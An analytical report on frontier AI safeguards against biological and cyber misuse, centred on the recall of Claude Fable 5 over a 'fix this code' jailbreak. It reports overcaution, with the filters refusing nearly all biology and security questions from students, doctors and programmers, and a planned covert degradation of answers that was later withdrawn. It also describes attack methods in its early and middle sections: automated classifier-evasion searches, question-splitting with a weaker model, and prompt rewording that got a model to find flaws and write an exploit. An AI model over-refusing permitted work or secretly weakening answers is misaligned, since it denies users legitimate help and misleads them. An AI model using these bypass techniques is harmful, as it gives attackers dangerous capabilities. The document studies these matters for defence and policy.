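The strongest attack tested uses an automated search to find text that makes the classifier misjudge the request. It leaves the question itself unchanged, and with it Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past the classifier Anthropic was using at the time in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The search probably takes many attempts, which monitoring might catch, but the text it finds can be reused.

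Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on long projects. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, they cut Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Most of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from months of advice on a failing experiment. Even so, Zhu and colleagues conclude, as Gleave does, that developers shouldn't count on this loss of performance. It is shrinking, and the best attackers already avoid it.

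### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if he can break his project into questions that look innocent. GTG-1002 did this with hacking. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method for biology. The simulated attacker has a weak model that refuses nothing and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model divides a forbidden question into harmless ones, sends them to the strong model and combines the answers.

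The experiment required questions that the weak model couldn't answer and the strong model would refuse to answer. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed the filters. When asked these directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. When the weak model split the questions up, the attacker got 45% to 51% right, depending on how well the weak model split them. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 19%.

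These figures need some discounting. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so an attacker who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 50%. The researchers also treated an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, without asking biologists. The result shows that refusals leak useful information, but not that a novice could assemble a weapon from that information.

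Filters that look at one request at a time did badly at spotting the pieces. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, an off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76. When Brown and colleagues had a stronger model review the 30 most suspicious requests in each user's history, the score rose to 0.86. An attacker could still weaken this defense by hiding the questions among many harmless ones or spreading them over several accounts.

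Even a much better detector would struggle with so few attackers. Suppose ten of a million biology users are dangerous, and a detector catches nine of them while flagging only 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for each attacker it caught. Staff could investigate them all only if each check were quick, but quick checks would be unreliable because ordinary scientists ask the same questions. Verifying who biology users are in advance makes this easier by leaving fewer strangers to investigate.

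### GovAI's proposals for a common standard

GovAI's June 2026 technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations for evaluating such safeguards. It has not gone through formal peer review.

Under the first two, companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results for each kind of biological risk, including how many harmless requests the safeguards block. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass, which is in effect the jailbreak tax. Outsiders could then compare companies on the parts of the risk estimate that tests can measure, without having to agree on how many people want to make a biological weapon.

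The third recommendation is to judge each version of a product separately, since a company may offer the same model with weaker safeguards on another platform or to certain customers. Judging only the best-protected version would miss easier ways to misuse the model.

The next two would have companies specify in advance how safeguards must become stricter as models give more uplift, and how the companies will reassess those safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. This would help with a gap in Anthropic's thresholds, which use a single label, CB-1, for both Opus 4 and the much more capable Mythos 5.1.

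Finally, GovAI recommends giving vetted researchers fuller access, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes its restrictions. This could reduce the harm that broad filters do to legitimate science. It would also concentrate the risk in a smaller group whose members know enough biology to use the answers. The oversight has to be effective, especially because a vetted virologist's stolen account would be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks.

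The report acknowledges that current evaluations focus largely on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines how companies might combine all of these into "safeguard levels" that show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. Until evaluators can test the neglected parts, a high score would be weak evidence that a product can stop an attacker who splits up his questions, because stopping him depends mostly on knowing who he is and reading his requests together.

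## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it acknowledged that no model's safeguards could be perfect. Three days later, the US government treated a bypass of those safeguards as grounds for cutting off access. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

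### From launch to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the public version, so only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using those abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

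Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and sells access to its models, tested Fable 5 within days. Its researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that test the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit. Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

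Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model.

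The directive was an export control, and US rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had yielded "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter.

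### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X on June 13. He described Fable as Mythos with guardrails, and said that if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have advanced hacking abilities get them. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon that needed regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

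Another official told Axios anonymously that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a quick fix or pause would have prevented the episode. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

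A trivial rewording got past a filter on a model whose full abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. An official who learned this on the third day could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would find in three months.

On the robustness view, though, the safeguards should not have counted in the decision to release Fable 5, and the government didn't apply that view consistently. It had not objected to the launch, and it let the model return once Anthropic had blocked one technique, although someone was bound to find another.

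It also remains unclear what the government asked for. Sacks described a request to block one particular technique, while Anthropic's source described a demand to take down both models within 90 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic could quickly block one technique, but that nobody could promise there would never be another jailbreak of the same kind.

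### Anthropic's answer and the outside experts

Anthropic replied on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and said the flaws described there were minor, already known, and ones that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

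Anthropic's last claim is right if the government was applying a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every model. But the official quoted by Axios described a rule for models at or above the level of Mythos. In June, that rule would have stopped few releases besides Anthropic's, though it would reach other companies as their models improved. OpenAI soon held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models while the government reviewed them.

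Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on computer security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had made requests that defenders make every day, and that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the supposed weakness without making the model worse at defense. In a post calling on the government to lift the controls, she argued that defense improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

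Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at an AI security startup, organized an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations, whereas Mythos is dangerous because it can search a huge body of code, such as the whole Linux kernel, for hours and then write complete working attacks. He noted that Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

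He also objects to the lack of a written standard. When the FAA grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it broke and what it must do to get it flying again, whereas Anthropic did not know how to get its model back. His charitable explanation is that officials worried about cybersecurity overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, and his uncharitable one is that they wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. He also blames Anthropic for playing up Mythos as far beyond every other model.

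Some who favor tighter regulation agreed with him about the process. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

### Which claims outsiders checked

| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
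| The bypass was a reworded request to fix code | Anthropic | Moussouris read Amazon's report and agrees |
| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | Stamos and the other signers agree, from using those models; only Anthropic has described rerunning the test |
| Testers had found no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | FAR.AI also found none in July, but it used no adaptive attacks and tested the model with the new filter |
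| The new filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic | Government researchers tested the filter; their favorable opinion comes from Anthropic's post |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | None; an Anthropic source describes the demand differently |
| A China-linked group had reached Mythos | An unnamed source in Semafor | None |

Anthropic's account holds up better than the government's, but it is thinnest on the most important point. Anthropic reran the tests on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. It reports that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, and that many less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic named the models, so anyone with Amazon's test material can repeat the comparison.

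But the comparison used known flaws, most of them simple, so it shows only that the technique got nothing special out of Fable 5 on easy problems. "Fix this code" wasn't tested on code with a hidden flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Stamos points out that Amazon never claimed the more dangerous behavior. The researchers may have tried to get it and failed, in which case the government's fear would be unfounded, or they may not have tried, in which case it would be untested.

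The claim about universal jailbreaks also needs a qualification. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which says that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Mowshowitz adds that UK AISI said it was making progress toward a universal one. He considers this a more important finding than Amazon's, but Amazon's led to the recall.

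### The safety margin

Anthropic explained in a June 30 post why it considered the bypass minor. Some requests are clearly safe, and others are clearly dangerous, such as a request to chain several exploits into an attack. Many are ambiguous because both defenders and attackers make them. Anthropic's classifiers block the dangerous requests, the ambiguous ones and a safety margin of probably harmless ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

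The margin works because many jailbreaks only make a request look somewhat safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores risk from 0 to 100 and that requests scoring above 70 without a disguise are harmful. A disguise lowers the score by 20 or 50 points.

| Classifier blocks scores above | Harmless requests blocked | Riskiest request that passes with a 20-point disguise | With a 50-point disguise |
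|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (no margin) | None | 90 | 100 |
| 40 (wide margin) | Those between 40 and 70 | 60 | 90 |

With the wide margin, both disguises still get past the classifier, but the smaller one gets the attacker only harmless answers, while the larger one gets him harmful ones. The margin therefore protects only against small disguises, and because of it legitimate users always lose everything between 40 and 70.

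On this basis, Anthropic adds a category for minor jailbreaks alongside narrow harmful and universal ones. A minor jailbreak reaches only requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

That classification is convincing for the patches but less so for the one exploit demonstration. In July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should allow and block. Fixing simple or already known flaws is on the benign list. Finding flaws that other tools can find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often blocks as part of the margin. But writing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic means to block, and it says specifically that it blocks automatic exploit generation. By these categories, Amazon's researchers got past the margin once. Anthropic's better defense is that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write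 the same exploit, so the breach gave an attacker no new capability.

Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find flaws that other models can find and stop it from finding those they can't. But a request to fix a file may not show which kind the file contains, and the person asking may not know. A classifier that reads the answer can detect what the model found, but it still has to estimate how hard the flaw would have been for a weaker model to find. Until somebody can do this reliably, a developer has to choose between blocking much ordinary maintenance and occasionally letting through a discovery that only the strongest model could make.

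A wide margin also gives outsiders more bypasses to report, because any trick that gets a blocked request answered is technically a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Stamos said that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would do what Amazon asked without any trick, because neither had the filter that Amazon got past. A government that counts bypasses would therefore have faulted Fable 5 for failing to block what those models allowed freely, and a developer could avoid such trouble by blocking less.

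### What the fix achieved

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

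The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how often a different phrasing, which an attacker would try next, would succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but published no figure for the increase. This partly supports Moussouris's warning that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

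When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who types "fix this code" still gets an answer that is just as useful for these flaws, and the new filter adds almost no protection against what Amazon demonstrated. The filter's value depends on whether the same request would have gotten something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't produce, which hasn't been tested. If so, the fallback is sensible, since it limits the attacker to the weaker model's abilities and still gives a programmer some help.

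### How the severity scales work

The dispute was partly about how severe a jailbreak must be to require action, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, after Fable 5 returned. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

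Raters score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores:

- Capability gain, another name for uplift. Unreliable output that an expert has to sort through lowers the score.
- Breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little skill with language models the attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
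- Discoverability, or how easily he can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, raters may raise the total, for example when the developer has no quick fix or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, but they may not lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 followed in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to help organizations decide which weaknesses to fix first. The framework scores jailbreaks on four factors, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it with CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework until then.

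| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as the model could manage without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
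| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Their sum gives a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling, so even a widely known jailbreak that takes no effort to use rates low if its gain is zero. The gain shrinks once other tools offer the same capability, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

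### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The scores below are estimates from what each side said about the bypass as of June 12, not official ratings.

| Factor | Anthropic's account | Government's account | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | Weaker models do the same, or the bypass opens part of Mythos |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | A three-word request, followed by manual work |
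| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | Unpublished, but easy to stumble on |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | |

The two accounts produce similar sums but very different ratings. On Anthropic's account, the zero for capability gain keeps the rating at the bottom whatever the other scores are, and Anthropic's own draft would rate the bypass CJS-0. On the government's account, the bypass falls in the middle of the scale. Sacks's language about operating a cyberweapon would justify a 3 for capability gain and probably a higher score for scope, but no account of Amazon's report describes anything that broad.

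Anthropic and the government could agree on three of the four factors, but they disagree about what to compare. Anthropic compares the answers Amazon obtained with the answers other models give, while the government considered what else the same weakness might release from the model behind the filter. Both frameworks use Anthropic's comparison, because they score a jailbreak by what it has been shown to unlock. This suits a regulator poorly, because a score of zero can mean either that the jailbreak unlocks nothing new or that nobody has yet tried it on a hard enough problem.

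A better test would settle most of the disagreement. Testers could give Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several weaker models the same request, using code with difficult, unpublished flaws. Everyone would agree on a score of 0 if the bypassed Fable 5 found only what the weaker models found. If it found nearly everything Mythos 5 found, the score would be 3, and the government would have been right to worry.

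The recall also raised the score for ease of discovery from 2 to 3, because Kahn and others had printed the three words by June 15. Publishing them did no harm while Fable 5 was offline, but it meant the new filter had to stop a technique that anyone could look up.

### Who should do the rating

The capability gain decides the rating, so whoever measures it largely decides the outcome. Anthropic measured it for Fable 5, and a low score kept its product on the market. The company may well have measured honestly, and Moussouris and Stamos support its conclusion, but a customer or official can't tell whether a score of zero is honest or was chosen because it suited the company. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but worried that letting the company lay the groundwork for the industry's rules would entrench the companies that write them.

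The Forum's framework spreads the work among several companies but does not remove the conflict of interest, because the Forum's founders are among the companies whose models it will rate. Each founder benefits from lenient scores for its own models, and all of them benefit from a scale that rarely reaches "critical".

The government wasn't a neutral judge either. In February, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two were in litigation. Moussouris's politics don't affect whether Claude Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, but according to Kahn, an unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic had made things worse by consulting someone the administration saw as a "radical Democrat".

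CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for taking in reports of jailbreaks, reproducing each jailbreak and its variants, testing it on models from across the industry and rating it. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to withdrawing the model. One of the four measures used in the rating, depth, has no direct counterpart in the Forum's framework. It records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This is close to the distinction Stamos drew between Amazon's result and what Mythos can do.

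This arrangement is better than how either side acted in June, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Its ratings would be more credible if it published its method and each model's scores, and if a body outside the US government, such as UK AISI, could repeat the test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers also need effective ways to report jailbreaks to companies. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program for Fable 5 and promised the government early access to its models and safeguards, but both still depend on the company's goodwill.

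Developers should still make the first assessment, because they can see their own logs and act within hours. Companies that make safes also test their own products, but buyers rely on UL's rating. A developer could likewise give a jailbreak a provisional score and then hand the technique to an outside tester, whose score would count in deciding whether the model stays on sale.

Fable 5 could already pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. During the two-week review, Anthropic could have sent every request involving security or code repair to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. This would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing the model, and it would have closed the route that worried the White House while someone assessed how useful it was to an attacker.

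## What Claude Fable 5's filters cost legitimate users

The recall made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for 19 days, and its filters still deny it to some people whenever they ask about certain subjects. The filters have a wide safety margin, which limits weakly disguised attackers to innocuous answers but also catches students, doctors and programmers. The first section's formula should include this loss alongside the harm prevented.

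### What a flagged user gets

Claude's website and apps fall back to an Opus model automatically, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

At launch, Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The fallbacks mostly affected a few kinds of user, since the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Silicon Canals reports that testers at The Verge and Business Insider asked "What are mitochondria" and got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer also went to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered the filter almost as soon as they opened a new coding session. Another press report, *It blocked us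 at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, lists complaints from people who wanted help with a security architect's résumé and with laboratory management software.

People are more likely to post about absurd refusals than ordinary ones, so these anecdotes don't show how common the problem was. Independent testers found the same pattern, however. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The filters would hardly have affected people who never ask about science, but scientists using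 the API without a fallback could have found dozens of better models.

Vals AI got the 93.18% by letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, so on exam questions the fallback made up for most of the loss. It may make up for less on long projects. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work, the safeguards triggered on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over. Those tasks may have been harder, in which case the fallback explains only part of the gap.

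### Why most flags are false

As with the detector for dangerous biology users in an earlier section, rare misuse means that nearly all flags are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 10 million sessions with a model, that 100 of those sessions are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones. The share of flags that point to a real case is

(malicious sessions × share caught) ÷ (malicious sessions × share caught + harmless sessions × false positive rate)

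| Malicious sessions | False positive rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious sessions flagged | Real cases among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 95 | 1 in 527 |
| 100 | 5% | 500,000 | 95 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 49,950 | 9,500 | about 1 in 6 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 499,500 | 9,500 | about 1 in 54 |

Catching all 100 malicious sessions instead of 95 would only raise the share of flags that are real from 1 in 527 to 1 in 501. For half of the flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless sessions. A larger share of flags are real for common misuse such as fraud, as the last two rows show.

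Anthropic's figure of under 5% includes ambiguous requests that the company intends to divert, so it is not a false positive rate. But by the same arithmetic, almost everyone who sent those requests was also innocent.

Whether this is too many depends on how much each flag inconveniences users and how much harm each malicious session could do. At the 5% rate, the filter diverts about 5,260 harmless sessions for every malicious one it catches. If each diversion wastes one minute, users lose about 88 hours per malicious session. That loss is worth accepting to stop someone who might cause an epidemic, but not to stop a scam email. Automatic fallback is also more practical than investigation at this scale, because nobody has to look into half a million people.

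A wide filter should be judged against a narrower one. If the 5% filter caught 99 malicious sessions and the 0.5% filter caught 95, catching the extra four would take 450,000 more diversions, or 1,875 hours of users' time for each of the four. A developer can justify even that in biology, but only if the wider filter does catch more malicious sessions.

### The August and September changes

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Staff had rewritten the filter's rules to spell out harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. Fable 5 would now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. If the mix of requests in the tests resembled real traffic, about 85% of the biology requests the old filter diverted were ones Anthropic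 later considered safe to answer.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the company conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its examples show why it is hard to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

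The 85% figure first described all biology fallbacks, but in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, it describes harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under either definition, a student would notice the improvement and a virologist would not.

According to the same announcement, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Further down, it says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in the rules, not from a filter that better recognizes harmless requests. The model still hands over requests for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems), writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic treats the last as more typical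 of attackers, who often lack the source code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 offers a cleaner comparison. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real security-related traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

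### How much protection the changes gave up

There is some evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 was "comparably robust" to Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, which gets 400 calls to the protected model, learns when a filter has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point and try another route. Testers at Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions they got an exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

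These tests measure violations of the new rules, so they don't measure what Anthropic gave up by relaxing the old ones. When an automated attacker built by the testing company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code, that didn't count as a failure, because the policy now allows it. In June, the government cut off Fable 5 over a request that led it to find flaws, and less than three months later anyone could ask Fable 5.1 to find them in source code.

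The best support for that change comes from a test of Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic gave it pieces of open-source software and asked it to find a flaw and turn it into an attack. It found something in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already searched for flaws for any user. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious kind of attack on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. It therefore seems sensible to allow the search and block the exploit. The result is weaker evidence about rare flaws, because Anthropic chose software in which it already knew of inputs that cause a crash.

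The evidence is much thinner for biology. Anthropic reports checking that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often it misses. An explanation of mitochondria is no use to a weapon maker, so most of the 85% probably didn't weaken protection. But Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a good deal of help from harmless-looking questions, and a filter that lets more of them through gives such an attacker more help. Measuring how often the old and new filters miss the same set of disguised and divided requests would show whether the change made misuse easier.

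### Comparing refusals across models

A developer can make a model look safe by having it refuse everything near a dangerous subject. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests for this by pairing each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to copy a crime and a request for a history of that crime. A panel of three language models checks the answers to each harmful request against a list of harmful details written for that request, and the risk score is the average share of those details it finds. Another model counts refusals of the harmless requests.

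| Model | Risk score (lower is safer) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests, although the models at the extremes of the table fit that pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave riskier answers than o3 and also refused more harmless requests. Scale AI ranks o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet equal on risk because the difference is within the margin of error, but Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. Some over-refusal is therefore poor judgment that a developer can fix without making the model more dangerous.

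These models are all older than Fable 5. The benchmark also contains as many harmful requests as harmless ones, so it can't show what share of flags in ordinary use would be correct. Its harmless requests resemble harmful ones by design, so 21% is far higher than the rate an average user would have met.

Tests of over-refusal mislead if they leave out the classifiers around the model. In Anthropic's tests, which ran without the classifiers, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai. When Vals AI tested the same model, the classifiers stopped nearly every biology question.

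### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on requests for help developing leading language models, such as designing chips or building training systems. Anthropic said it worried that the model might speed up rivals who lacked comparable safeguards. Users would not have known when the restriction applied. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which explained that Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers rather than fall back to another model. It would do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

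Researchers found the passage in a 319-page document within hours of the release on June 9. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next afternoon Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests now go openly to an Opus model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to withhold this kind of help, but calls it a serious mistake to hide that it was doing so.

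One argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers learn much less from a weakened answer than from an open refusal. The programs that broke the twelve published defenses learned from every response. An attacker who gets an open refusal knows to try something else, but he may waste days on a weakened answer.

But a filter that secretly weakens answers also does so for legitimate users. They can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question, complaining or switching to another model, but they may build on a deliberately poor answer without realizing it. They also have reason to doubt answers that nobody has weakened. Suppose an engineer's requests normally get a bad answer 5% of the time and a hidden filter spoils another 1%. About one bad answer in six would then be deliberate, and the engineer could not tell which.

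Hidden limits also prevent outsiders from counting false positives. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter. The hidden version would also have had false positives, but users would not have known enough to report them.

Visible fallback doesn't solve this completely. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

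### Who still bears the cost

| User | At launch in June 2026 | With Fable 5.1 in September | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and patients | Nearly all biology questions diverted | Far fewer diversions | Rarely needed |
| Biology researchers | Nearly all biology work diverted | Research and drug development still diverted | Life sciences access program |
| Programmers securing their own code | Many ordinary tasks diverted | May search source code for flaws | Anthropic's code-scanning product |
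| Penetration testers | Diverted | Still diverted | Cybersecurity access program |

Anthropic's access programs loosen safeguards for vetted users. Its Cyber Verification Program originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On October 6 the company relaunched it with three levels of access that include Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the U.S. government, had enrolled its first participants by August. By November, researchers and security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

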